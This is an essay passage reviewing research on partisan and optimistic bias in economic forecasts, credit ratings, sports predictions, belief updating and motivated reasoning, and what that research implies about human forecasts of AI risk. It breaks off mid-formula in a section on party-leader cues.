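Under Democratic presidents, the Republicans' forecasts missed actual growth by an average of 1.50 points and the Democrats' by 1.42. Under Republican presidents, the figures were 3.16 and 2.80. The Republicans' disadvantage was 0.27 points larger when their own party held office, but with a standard error of 0.39, this could easily be chance. Kay and colleagues then adjusted for each economist's usual accuracy and for how hard each month was to forecast, and got a smaller but statistically significant estimate of 0.165 points.

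Party affiliation explains little of the total error. If a Republican economist had matched the Democrats under Republican presidents, her error would still have been almost nine-tenths as large, because both camps failed to foresee most of what went wrong.

The effect of optimism on accuracy also depends on how the economy happened to perform. All four US recessions in these years began under Republican presidents. When growth falls short of everyone's forecast, a forecast that is 0.45 points more optimistic has 0.45 points more error, and when growth beats everyone's forecast, it has 0.45 points less. If growth never landed between the two camps' forecasts, an average increase in error of 0.165 points would mean that growth fell short of both about 68% of the time. Had growth been stronger under Republican presidents, the optimists might have looked better informed. The survey yielded more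 than 6,000 scored forecasts, but the White House changed party only five times, so the accuracy result is less certain than the gap between the two camps' forecasts.

### Why the gap appeared only in growth

The researchers found no significant partisan gap in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. Kay and colleagues explain this with a model in which forecasters combine noisy evidence with a prior belief that politics has shaped. In the textbook version of such a model,

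forecast = w × evidence + (1 − w) × prior,

where w is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in the evidence. Suppose that two economists see the same evidence but start from priors of 2% and 3%. If the noise is as large as the uncertainty in their priors, w is 0.5 and their forecasts differ by half a point. If the noise variance is only a ninth as large, w is 0.9 and they differ by a tenth of a point. GDP is harder to predict than the other variables, so beliefs about politics have more influence on it.

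Inflation provides a partial check. It stayed near 2% for most of the period, and the two camps' forecasts agreed. When it rose under Joe Biden and became harder to predict, Republican economists forecast higher inflation than Democrats did. The 2023 slides also offer a simpler explanation: forecasters think political decisions affect GDP more than they affect the other variables.

Lakdawala says the findings challenge the assumption that combining diverse experts eliminates their individual biases. If half the economists in a survey raise their forecasts by 0.4 points and the others don't change theirs, the average rises by 0.2 points.

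### Credit analysts who rate the same company

A change of president can mislead researchers if Republican and Democratic analysts cover different industries. A Republican analyst who covers oil companies may upgrade them under a Republican president because the new policies really help them. Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2019) avoided this problem in *Partisan Professionals* by studying credit ratings, the grades that agencies give companies for their ability to repay debt. Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's often rate the same company at the same time, and their press releases name the analysts responsible.

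Kempf and Tsoutsoura searched for the analysts' names in the voter records of New York City, New Jersey and Illinois, and used age and postcode to distinguish people with the same name. They matched 557 of the 1,211 analysts who worked in New York and Chicago. Of these, 39% were Democrats, 34% were Republicans and 26% had no party. Together they rated 1,984 companies between 2000 and early 2018.

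The researchers then used a fixed effect for every combination of company and quarter, which compares each analyst only with others who rated the same company in the same quarter. Any real change in the company's prospects affects all these analysts equally, so it cannot explain differences between them. Further fixed effects removed steady differences between the parties and differences between the agencies' methods in each quarter. Adding a fixed effect for each analyst, which removes any personal tendency to be harsh or lenient, barely changed the result.

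Analysts whose party did not hold the presidency lowered ratings by 0.0134 notches more per quarter than other analysts did. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from BB to BB−. Over a four-year term, the difference adds up to 0.21 notches, equivalent to rating about one company in five a notch lower. The effect is small compared with real differences between companies, but about as large as the difference in temperament between a typical analyst and one at the 75th percentile of harshness.

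Credit analysts with no party affiliation serve as a neutral comparison group, which the growth forecasts lack. Compared with them, Republican analysts gave more generous ratings under Republican presidents and harsher ones under Democratic presidents. Democratic analysts rarely differed significantly from the neutral group. The effect was stronger among analysts who voted often. The abstract of the final version of *Partisan Professionals*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2021, reports the same overall pattern.

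The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Kempf and Tsoutsoura multiplied each rating change by the later change in the company's credit spread, the extra interest investors demand for holding its debt instead of government debt. A downgrade counted as accurate if the spread then widened. Analysts from the party out of power scored about 8% of a standard deviation worse over four quarters. The difference was significant at the 5% level over two and four quarters but not over one or eight.

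This test could not compare analysts on the same company in the same quarter, and a downgrade may itself widen the spread. It also measures only relative accuracy, so the analysts who supported the president may have been biased too. Still, the more pessimistic partisans were less accurate in this case, while among the economists the more optimistic partisans were less accurate, so neither leaning was reliably more accurate.

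### Wishes or different economic theories

An economist who believes that tax cuts boost growth should forecast higher growth when a tax-cutting president takes office, even if she dislikes him. Kay and colleagues prefer this explanation of partisan differences in forecasts to favouritism towards one's own side. Using Google search data, they found that Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were in the news.

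Some of the evidence from credit ratings also supports it. Analysts' party made no difference to their ratings of companies whose shares move little with the market, and Kempf and Tsoutsoura's *Partisan professionals*, on VoxEU, reports that it made none to ratings of foreign companies in an earlier sample. An analyst who was merely in a bad mood after an election would presumably rate those companies more harshly too. The ratings diverged in November 2016, when the election result became known, and not in January 2017, when Trump took office. Kempf and Tsoutsoura take this as evidence that Democratic analysts expected worse conditions and were not trying to sabotage the new president.

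A difference in economic theory explains other results less well. Kempf and Tsoutsoura asked 57 current and former credit analysts to rate the current economy on a four-point scale while a Republican was president. In this small sample, Republicans rated it about 0.4 points higher than Democrats did, not far below the 0.57-point gap among the general public. People with different theories of taxation should disagree more about the future than about present conditions. Tax cuts also need the approval of Congress, yet control of the House and Senate did not help predict credit ratings once the researchers accounted for the president's party. The growth forecasts did shift with control of Congress around midterm elections, so the two studies conflict on this point.

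Both explanations can be true of the same person. Someone may sincerely believe that tax cuts work and have picked up that belief from her party. Kempf and Tsoutsoura leave open whether analysts react like sports fans whose team has won or whether party affiliation merely reflects deeper ideological differences. Paying members of the public for correct answers shrinks partisan gaps, but a bonus would do little to change a sincere belief.

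Forecasters may also publish numbers they do not believe. *Biased Forecasts and Voting*, a study of the Brexit referendum, models a forecaster who favours one side and must choose between lying to influence the vote and keeping a reputation for honesty. The Wall Street Journal prints its forecasters' names, which gives them both an audience to influence and a reputation to protect.

The motive behind a biased forecast matters less for predicting errors than for judging character. A sincere but mistaken theory of tax cuts produces the same bias as wishful thinking. The motive matters more for correcting the error, since an economist can watch for her own hopes but will see no reason to discount a theory she thinks is right.

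### An equivalent test for AI

A comparable event in AI would reverse what a forecaster hopes for or stands to gain, while leaving the person unchanged. Joining or leaving an AI company, winning or losing a grant, and buying or selling shares can all do this. No published study appears to have scored the same people's AI forecasts before and after such a change.

A new job would be a weaker test than an election because people choose their employers, perhaps after their views have already shifted, and new employees see unreleased models and internal plans. An election doesn't give Republican economists private information like this.

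Researchers could get closer to the original design by studying events that forecasters did not choose, such as the sudden collapse of a funder or the purchase of one company by another. They could compare the people affected with colleagues whose income did not change, and ask about matters where inside knowledge helps little. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* (2026) examines whether political alignment between financial analysts and corporate executives distorts earnings forecasts. An AI version could track predictions about a company when it gains or loses a leader whom some forecasters admire and others distrust.

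Even a well-designed study would face the tax-cut problem. Suppose a researcher joins a company because she trusts its safety plans, then lowers her estimate of the danger from AI. She may be defending her employer, or she may reason that the danger is lower now that the company has more good people. Evidence about the long-run effects of AI is also much thinner than evidence about growth two quarters ahead, so prior beliefs would carry more weight and the camps would disagree more, even if every member weighed the evidence correctly.

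## Optimism as a personal trait and as a wish

The economists who forecast faster growth under their own party's president may have been hoping for good news, or they may have believed that tax cuts would raise growth. Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of hope, and they study three things that people usually call optimism. Dispositional optimism is a general expectation that things will turn out well. Unrealistic optimism is a forecast about one's own life that is more favorable than the facts justify. Desirability bias is the tendency to rate an outcome as more likely because one wants it.

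An optimistic temperament and wishful thinking don't always go together. A gloomy investor can still show desirability bias by talking herself into believing that the share she has just bought will rise, and a cheerful person may have accurate expectations about his own health.

### The Life Orientation Test

Researchers usually measure dispositional optimism with the revised Life Orientation Test. People rate their agreement with ten statements from 0 to 4, but four are fillers that don't count. Of the other six, three are hopeful, such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best", and three are gloomy, such as "If something can go wrong for me, it will". Gloomy answers count in reverse, and the total runs from 0 to 24. Someone who answers 3 to every hopeful statement and 1 to every gloomy one scores 3 × 3 + 3 × (4 − 1) = 18.

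A person who strongly agrees with all six statements scores 12, the same as someone who is neutral about all of them. Scheier and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism versus pessimism*, suggest that optimism and pessimism may be two related dimensions instead of opposite ends of one. They reanalysed 61 samples (221,133 people) to compare how well the presence of optimism and the absence of pessimism predict physical health. If the two dimensions are separate, an AI forecaster could have both unusually strong hopes and unusually strong fears, which a single score would hide.

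The test's questions are about a person's own life, not technology or the future of humanity, so its relevance to AI forecasts is uncertain. One experiment suggests that the trait also affects judgements of impersonal events. *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* found that people with high scores overestimated the chance that an abstract shape would be followed by a reward. The bias disappeared as they became less uncertain. The paper describes optimism as a prior belief that evidence gradually outweighs, much like the political priors in Kay and colleagues' model of growth forecasts. If that is right, temperament should matter most where there is least evidence. However, the optimists in this experiment did not misjudge the chance of losses, so it does not support the idea that optimists underrate disasters.

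### Comparing oneself with others

Psychologists often look for unrealistic optimism by asking people whether they are more or less likely than others to experience something. If nearly everyone claims better prospects than average, many of them must be wrong, but hope may not be the reason. In figures from a 2017 correction to *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, respondents rated themselves more likely than others to own a home, which they thought about 72% of people would do, but less likely to live past 90, which they thought about 23% would do. Both events are desirable, so hope should have raised both ratings. People may instead be thinking mainly about their own chances, which are high for common events and low for rare ones, and overlooking that other people's chances are too.

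### Experiments that vary what people want

Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that such figures cannot show that wishes cause expectations. Voters may come to prefer a candidate because he looks likely to win, or something they know about him may make him seem both attractive and likely to win. Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied what participants wanted and gave them no control over the result.

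Most of these experiments used games of chance. Typically, participants know what share of a pack of cards is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them money. They then predict whether the next card will be marked. Across 12 samples totaling 841 people, wanting a card multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. For example, if 40% of people predict a marked card when it would cost them money, about 60% predict it when it would win them money. Encouraging or paying people to be accurate made no significant difference.

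The effect disappeared when experimenters asked how likely the card was to be drawn. In nine samples with 286 people, judgements of likelihood differed by an average of only 0.01 standard deviations between wanted and unwanted outcomes. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that someone who knows half the cards are marked can answer 50%. A yes-or-no prediction doesn't allow that answer, so people need another basis for choosing, most obviously the prize.

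Competitions and markets have no such obvious odds. Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments of this kind. In five of them, with 409 people, wanting an outcome raised its stated probability by an average of 0.20 standard deviations. With an effect that size, about 58% of people who want an outcome would give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't want it. The true effect may be smaller, because the other two experiments found nothing significant but reported too little detail to be included in the average.

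The individual results varied widely. In a darts contest between arbitrary teams, people rated their own team's chances of winning 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. In a trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammate on easy subjects and too pessimistic on hard ones. Their wishes were the same for both kinds of subject, so something else must have caused the pessimism. They may have overlooked that hard subjects were also hard for their opponents.

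Wishes may influence answers to surveys about AI, even though these surveys usually ask for probabilities. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way they can calculate the chance of drawing a particular card, so the small effect of wishes in competitions is probably a better guide than the null result in card games.

Desirability bias is also a poor basis for the usual accusation against AI pessimists. Almost nobody wants an AI catastrophe, so wishful thinking should lower nearly everyone's estimate of the danger. People who fear advanced AI presumably also want it to arrive late, so wishful thinking should make them predict its arrival too late. If they expect it early anyway, their hopes for the world can't be the reason. They might still want to be proved right for the sake of their reputations.

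### A season of football forecasts

Prizes in laboratory experiments may be too small to make anyone care much about the outcome, so Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied American football fans throughout the 2008 National Football League (NFL) season. They analysed 386 fans who completed at least 14 of 17 weekly surveys. Each week, the fans predicted the winner and points margin of the coming games. They could earn up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, and the best forecaster won a $50 gift card.

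On average, the fans' favourite teams won exactly half their games, but the fans picked them to win 69% of the time. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team to win if it was their favourite. The difference was still 16 points after Massey and colleagues controlled for bookmakers' expectations, the actual result, the quality of the teams and how well the fan knew them.

Fans were also more likely to pick a team if they merely liked it, and they picked their favourite more often when they especially wanted it to win. The bias was largest when the game looked close. When bookmakers' odds implied a 50% chance of winning, fans picked their favourite about 70% of the time.

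Feedback did not remove the bias. The bias shrank a little early in the season, then grew again, and was as strong after four months as after four weeks. The fans did get better at predicting which games their favourite team would win, which suggests that they learned from the results but stayed biased. That improvement is less certain than the bias, because it appeared in the fans' picks but not in their predicted margins.

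A fan's picks can exaggerate the bias in their beliefs. Someone who gives their team a 51% chance in every game should pick it every time if they want to be accurate. But the bias also appeared in the predicted margins, which don't force a choice between two teams. Fans may have been expressing loyalty instead of belief, although Massey and colleagues doubt that loyalty would produce a bias that shrinks when the result looks certain. Since the researchers did not assign anyone a favourite team, their controls can't rule out every other difference between fans.

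Professional knowledge doesn't seem to remove the bias either. Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* describes another study, in which fans' forecasts for their favourite teams added up to more than 300 wins. The league's 32 teams then played 16 games each, so they could win only 256 in total. Reporters at the sports network ESPN were overoptimistic too.

People who predict football games get clear results every week, which makes football a nearly ideal setting for learning. Forecasters of AI's long-run effects get far less feedback, so any wishful bias they have is unlikely to correct itself.

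### The belief-updating task

One possible reason for the persistence of optimism is that people learn more from good news than from bad. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, tested this with 19 young adults in a brain scanner. The participants went through these steps for each of 80 misfortunes, such as cancer or robbery:

1. They imagined the event happening to them.
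2. They estimated the chance that it would.
3. They saw the average chance for someone in similar circumstances.
4. In a second session, they estimated their own chance again.

Someone who first estimates 40% and then learns that the average is 30% has received good news. If she revises her estimate to 31%, she has moved 9 of the 10 points towards the average. Someone who first estimates 10% and learns the same average has received bad news. If he revises his estimate to 14%, he has moved only 4 of the 20 points.

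Sharot and colleagues found this kind of asymmetry in all 19 participants. For each additional 10 points of error, participants adjusted their estimates by about 7 more points after good news, but only about 3 more after bad news. They remembered both kinds of news equally well, so forgetting did not explain the difference.

Participants also took the Life Orientation Test. In one region of the right frontal lobe, brain activity tracked the size of bad-news errors less closely in the 11 people with above-average scores than in the other 8. This is the study's main link between the updating asymmetry and temperament, but it rests on very few people and concerns brain activity, not forecast accuracy.

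### Whether the asymmetry is a statistical artefact

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that the task can make unbiased people look optimistic. People often have good reasons to think that their own risk differs from the average. A person who reasons according to Bayes' theorem would calculate

personal odds = average odds × likelihood ratio.

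The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability, and the likelihood ratio expresses what the person knows about themselves. Suppose two non-smokers both have good reason to think their odds of a disease are half the average, so the ratio is 0.5. The first believes the average risk is 40%, so she estimates her own at 25%. The second believes it is 20%, so he estimates his own at 11.1%. Both then learn that the average is 30%, so each should now estimate their own risk at 17.6%.

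The first person's estimate falls by 7.4 points and the second person's rises by 6.5. Both were wrong about the average by 10 points and both followed Bayes' theorem, but the first person, who received good news, changed their estimate more.

The original method would also misclassify the first person's news. It labels the news as bad because the average of 30% is higher than her own estimate of 25%, but the news is good because she had expected the average to be 40%. The usual scoring counts her correct response as a move in the wrong direction, which makes people look worse at learning from bad news. Shah and colleagues ran simulations and five experiments, and found no evidence of optimistic updating when they compared people with the Bayesian standard.

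Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reply that two earlier studies had asked people to estimate the average risk. The asymmetry persisted when the researchers used those estimates to classify the news. Garrett and Sharot add that the mathematical asymmetry favours good news only if likelihood ratios are mostly below 1, and reverses if they are mostly above 1. In their own data on 32 people, the average ratio was 1.12, and people followed Bayes' theorem more closely after good news than after bad.

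Shah and colleagues had also found that people responded more to bad news than to good when the events were pleasant. Garrett and Sharot attribute this to most of the listed events being uncommon. If an event has a 10% chance, an estimate can be 90 points too high but only 10 points too low, so the biggest corrections are downwards. A downward correction is good news about an illness but bad news about a party. Garrett and Sharot simulated people who had no hopes about the events, guessed at random, and then moved their guesses a random distance towards the true figure. With the list of mostly uncommon events, they seemed optimistic about misfortunes and pessimistic about pleasant events.

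Garrett and Sharot then tested 142 people on events with chances centred on 50%, where the simulation had produced no such bias. For negative events, people changed their estimates by an average of 10.66 points after good news and 6.62 after bad. For positive events, the averages were 8.71 and 7.79 points. This study avoids the problem of uncommon events, but the researchers did not ask people what they thought the average chance was, so some of the news may still have been misclassified. They also excluded 56 people whose answers suggested possible depression, so the results describe people in fairly good spirits and provide little evidence about pessimists.

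If the asymmetry comes from hope, it should disappear for events that people have no feelings about. *Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total. It found asymmetric updating even for neutral events, but the results varied between samples and methods of analysis.

In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) reply that three of the four methods Burton and colleagues used showed no such bias. They also ran a new study, which asked 100 people to estimate the chance of events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and found no asymmetry. Unlike Burton and colleagues' study, theirs was not preregistered.

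Other research doesn't settle the matter. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* finds that people are often conservative, adjusting their beliefs less than the evidence warrants, as even Tetlock's foxes did. Karnick (2022), in *Assessing the effect of negative mood states on valence-dependent belief updating*, found that making people sad reduced the asymmetry. This suggests that feelings contribute to it, although sadness may also have changed people's first estimates and therefore the size of any artefact.

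Some people probably respond more to good news than to bad news about their own lives, but the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the events and the analysis. The task's results are not a good reason to assume that a particular AI forecaster ignores bad news about AI. Its participants judged personal risks and were often given a clear figure, whereas AI forecasters disagree about what the evidence means and sometimes about whether a development is good news.

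### Depression and realism

If ordinary people are too optimistic, pessimists might be more accurate. Psychologists call one version of this idea depressive realism, the theory that depressed people see the world more accurately than others do.

*Depressive realism* (Moore and Fresco, 2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants to test whether depressed people judge more accurately. The results favoured depressed people by 0.15 standard deviations in studies without an objective standard of accuracy, but by only 0.03 in studies that could check answers against the facts.

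*Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, by the journalist Eric Dolan (2026), describes a more recent study that compared forecasts with what happened. Joseph Maffly-Kipp and colleagues recruited 372 adults with very high or very low levels of depressive symptoms. The participants estimated the chance that each of 40 everyday events would happen to them in the coming month. They later reported which events had happened, and repeated the survey after one and two months.

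People with many symptoms underestimated how often good things would happen, while people with few symptoms overestimated it. Tetlock's most extreme boomsters and doomsters similarly erred in opposite directions. People with more symptoms were also less accurate about negative events, but they did not consistently overestimate or underestimate them.

Maffly-Kipp and colleagues also tracked how people revised their forecasts. When a good event happened, people with many symptoms readily raised their expectations for the next month, but they often lowered them again by the third survey. They were less likely to reverse a revision to a forecast of a negative event. Their pessimism could therefore persist through a run of good news, as the football fans' optimism persisted through their teams' defeats.

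Depression is not the same as a pessimistic temperament, and people partly control events such as taking a trip or quarrelling with a partner. The study also left out people with moderate symptoms, who may be the most accurate. Still, it doesn't support trusting forecasters more because they are gloomy.

### Personality and attitudes to AI

For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US adults in June 2023 to look for links between personality and views of AI. The survey measured agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and PsyPost reports that most people disagreed with them. It did not ask for a P(doom), a common shorthand for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

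People viewed AI's large-scale impact more favourably if they scored higher on agreeableness (a tendency to be warm and cooperative), reported better social skills or higher self-esteem, or had a greater affinity for technology. They viewed it less favourably if they were lonelier or scored higher on neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood).

These associations are with attitudes, not forecasting errors, and a person can worry a great deal about a catastrophe they consider improbable. Affinity for technology is also hard to interpret, because people who enjoy technology may know more about it, notice its benefits more or want it to succeed. The personality questionnaire measured five broad traits crudely, with only two questions for each.

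### The openness and neuroticism hypothesis

People argued about AI risk in a 2022 tournament and a later eight-week debate. Participants with high and low estimates of the risk mostly gave similar forecasts for the next few years but very different ones for 2100, and long discussion hardly narrowed their differences. Online commenters have proposed that personality explains this pattern.

The commenters suggest that neuroticism and openness to experience produce the disagreement. Neuroticism includes a general sense that the world is dangerous, and openness includes a willingness to take strange and unsettling ideas seriously. A forecast for the next few years can rely on data and recent trends, but an estimate of extinction by 2100 has to cover a vast number of possible futures, so it may depend more on a person's general assumptions about how often bizarre and terrible things happen. Personality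 is mostly stable, which would explain why the estimates barely moved in eight weeks. The commenters also suspect that experts who agree to spend months debating extinction with strangers are more open than their colleagues, which would make the participants unrepresentative.

The hypothesis fits the view that optimism is a prior that matters most when evidence is scarce. It would also help explain why, in the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for one catastrophe tended to do so for others. But a shared theory about how fragile civilisation is could produce the same correlation, and could be just as stable as personality. Tetlock's nuclear forecasts and Heninger's spot checks also count against the idea that a single sense of danger affects every answer.

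The survey of US adults supports at most half of the hypothesis. Respondents higher in neuroticism tended to view AI less favourably, but the study's abstract mentions no such link for openness, which the personality questionnaire also measures. People answering a short survey have not spent months weighing arguments, so their attitudes may depend more on personality than forecasters' estimates do.

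No published study appears to have tested the hypothesis on the forecasters themselves. Organisers could easily test it by giving participants a personality questionnaire before they make any forecasts, but they would need many participants. With 24, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, and the personality correlations among the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were much weaker.

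Even a strong correlation would not show that the open and anxious people were wrong, because they might be right to take an unfamiliar danger seriously. To find out, researchers would also have to score the same people's forecasts of AI harms against what happened. If neurotic forecasters overestimated the probability of harms and calmer forecasters with similar knowledge did not, the case for a pessimistic bias would be much stronger.

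## Experiments on persuasion and group loyalty

Belonging to a camp could cause forecasting errors even if the camp's members had the same temperaments as everyone else. Someone whose friends and colleagues share one view of AI may interpret new evidence in whatever way lets her keep agreeing with them. Surveys can't easily isolate this effect, because like-minded people seek one another out. Experimenters isolate it by randomly choosing what evidence people from opposed groups see and measuring how each group responds. Most of these experiments have studied American Democrats and Republicans.

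### One table with two sets of labels

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that people interpret evidence in ways that protect their standing in the groups they depend on. An ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, so being wrong does her no harm, but she may lose her community's trust if she disagrees with it. It can therefore be rational for her to interpret the evidence as her group does. People who reason well have the same incentive and are better at finding such interpretations, so they should be the most polarised. If people instead disagree because they understand science poorly, the best reasoners should be the least polarised.

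To test these predictions, Kahan and colleagues measured the numeracy of 1,111 US adults, which is their ability and inclination to reason with numbers. They then showed each person the results of a fictional experiment, which in one version was about a skin cream.

| Patients | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

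Participants saw only the counts and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. Many people notice that 223 users got better and only 75 got worse, or that more users than non-users got better. Both comparisons suggest that the cream works. The correct method is to compare the shares in the last column. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) calculate these shares in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. By that comparison, patients did better without the cream.

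Some participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reverses the correct answer. Others saw them in a table about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* describes a similar case, in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. In cities without gun control, it rose in 107 and fell in 21. A hasty reader compares 223 with 107 and concludes that gun control increases crime, although crime rose in a smaller share of the cities that had it.

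Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. In the skin-cream version, party made no meaningful difference and numeracy helped a great deal. About 75% of people in the top tenth for numeracy answered that version correctly, compared with 57% of people in the top tenth who were given the gun-control version. In the gun-control version, people were more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among those with low numeracy and 45 points among those with high numeracy.

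Numeracy helped people mainly when they liked the correct answer. Highly numerate conservatives were 21 points more likely than less numerate ones to recognise that a ban had increased crime, but only 3 points more likely to recognise that it had reduced crime. For liberals, the advantage was 32 points when the ban had reduced crime and 11 when it had increased crime. Kahan and colleagues infer that skilled people checked the arithmetic only when they disliked the hasty answer. However, the 20-point difference between the two partisan gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the study's estimate of the numeracy effect is very uncertain.

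### Replications

Later studies support the partisan gap better than the claim that numeracy widens it. Connor and colleagues list four earlier projects that reproduced the original result, including one by two of the original researchers and one in Australia about climate change. In their own study, they asked 746 people, mostly British, about immigration policy. People again did better when the correct answer suited their outlook, but the gap was no larger among the highly numerate.

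Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, ran a larger test with 2,355 people from a representative US panel. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, and numeracy helped about equally whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the partisan gap was 19 points among people with below-median numeracy and 2 points among those above the median. This reverses the original pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

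Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent success for the numeracy claim, six failures, including Connor and colleagues' study, and three mixed results. Some studies do not even find a partisan gap. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* gave 1,114 people tables about topics such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans.

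In the Good Judgment Project, more intelligent forecasters tended to be more accurate, so these results are a poor reason to dismiss AI experts by arguing that clever people are merely better at fooling themselves.

### Different prior beliefs without different motives

Even a reliable partisan gap may not come from loyalty. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, point out that when experimenters reverse a study's conclusion, they change both whether a reader welcomes it and how well it fits what the reader already believed. Even a reader with no stake in the answer has good reason to be suspicious of a surprising result.

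Suppose Ana and Ben read a study reporting that a new AI safety method works. Both hope it does. From their earlier reading, Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that it works, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. They agree that half of such studies are sound, that a sound study reports the truth 90% of the time, and that an unsound one does so 50% of the time.

If the study is sound, Ana expects a favourable report with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it is unsound, the probability is 0.5. After reading the favourable report, she should therefore put the chance that the study is sound at

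(0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60.

For Ben, the probability that a sound study would report favourably is only 0.26, so his answer is 0.34. If the study had reported that the method fails, their ratings would be swapped. Neither has done anything wrong, and both want the same result, but an observer could easily accuse them of trusting only the studies they like.

Ben can still learn from the study despite his low opinion of it. Averaged over sound and unsound studies, a favourable report has a 70% chance if the method works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, Ana's confidence in the method should rise from 80% to 90% and Ben's from 20% to 37%. Both multiply their odds by 7/3, but they still disagree by 53 percentage points.

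The same objection applies to the gun-control tables. Most people check a calculation when the answer seems implausible but not when it is what they expected. Numerate people may have caught more errors on one side simply because the wrong answer there surprised them.

Stagnaro and colleagues tested this by recording what people believed about the policy before they saw the table. People were about 6 points more likely to be right when the correct answer matched their prior belief. After accounting for this, they were still 8 points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their political identity. Prior beliefs therefore explain little of the original 9.3 points, unless the researchers' measure was too crude to capture them fully.

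Another approach is to study people whose hopes and expectations conflict, such as Donald Trump supporters who expected Hillary Clinton to win in 2016. In a study that Tappin described to PsyPost, people changed their forecasts most when new polls favoured the candidate they wanted. Most Trump supporters who expected Clinton to win did not give extra weight to polls that confirmed this expectation, and neither did most Clinton supporters who expected Trump to win. This is better evidence of motive than the tables provide, and it concerns forecasts. It also suggests looking for bias among people who forecast AI and expect outcomes they don't want.

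### Persuasion in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) draws on 23 survey experiments, some his own and others reanalysed or repeated, in *Persuasion in Parallel*, a draft of a book published in 2022. He compares people who randomly received an argument or piece of information with people who did not, and finds that no group moved away from the evidence in any of the experiments. He rejects the prediction, made by some theories of motivated reasoning, that unwelcome evidence will backfire and make people hold their original view more firmly.

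An opinion article, video or summary of a scientific finding typically moves people's views about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, in the direction it argues for. Between a third and a half of the effect remains ten days later. Opposed groups move in the same direction by similar amounts, so they end up about as far apart as they began, as Ana and Ben did.

Coppock and his colleagues ran an experiment on 860 workers from an online labour market and 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers. Some participants read a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. All participants then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7.

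| Participants | Effect on Republicans | Effect on Democrats | Party gap without the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | +1.13 | +0.54 | over 1 point |
| Policy professionals | +0.52 | +0.29 | about 2.5 points |

"Parallel" is a generous description of these numbers. Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, so the article widened the gap between them. Among the online workers, the difference between the parties' shifts is too large to attribute to chance. Among the professionals, the Democrats' shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Still, neither party's average moved away from the article's position, and Coppock mainly disputes the theory that people respond to persuasion that way.

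Coppock thinks earlier researchers confused people's dislike of a message with its effect on their views. People often call an unwelcome argument weak and then move slightly towards it, and Ben ought to respond the same way. A sceptic's scathing review of a paper on AI risk is therefore poor evidence that the paper didn't change the sceptic's views.

People can move towards an argument without becoming more accurate. Paul's article was persuasive even though, according to Coppock, it lacked strong evidence. If a camp's members mostly read one another's work, each article could move them a little in the same direction, and they could end up far from the truth without resisting evidence. Coppock suspects that groups disagree mainly because they encounter different information and because of group cues, which are messages about who supports what. He leaves group cues out of his theory because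 they can move opposed groups in opposite directions.

### Arguments against cues from party leaders

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether a cue from a trusted leader makes people unreceptive to arguments, and reported the results in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 people who had voted for their own party's candidate, Trump or Joe Biden, in 2020. Each person gave opinions on 5 of 24 issues, according to the researchers' own account, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy). Before each answer, participants saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both or neither.

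For example, some Trump voters learned that Trump supported waterboarding terrorism suspects. Some read that, according to a Senate report, such methods rarely produced reliable intelligence. The design lets researchers write the average opinion as

opinion = baseline + effect of cue + effect of argument + interaction,

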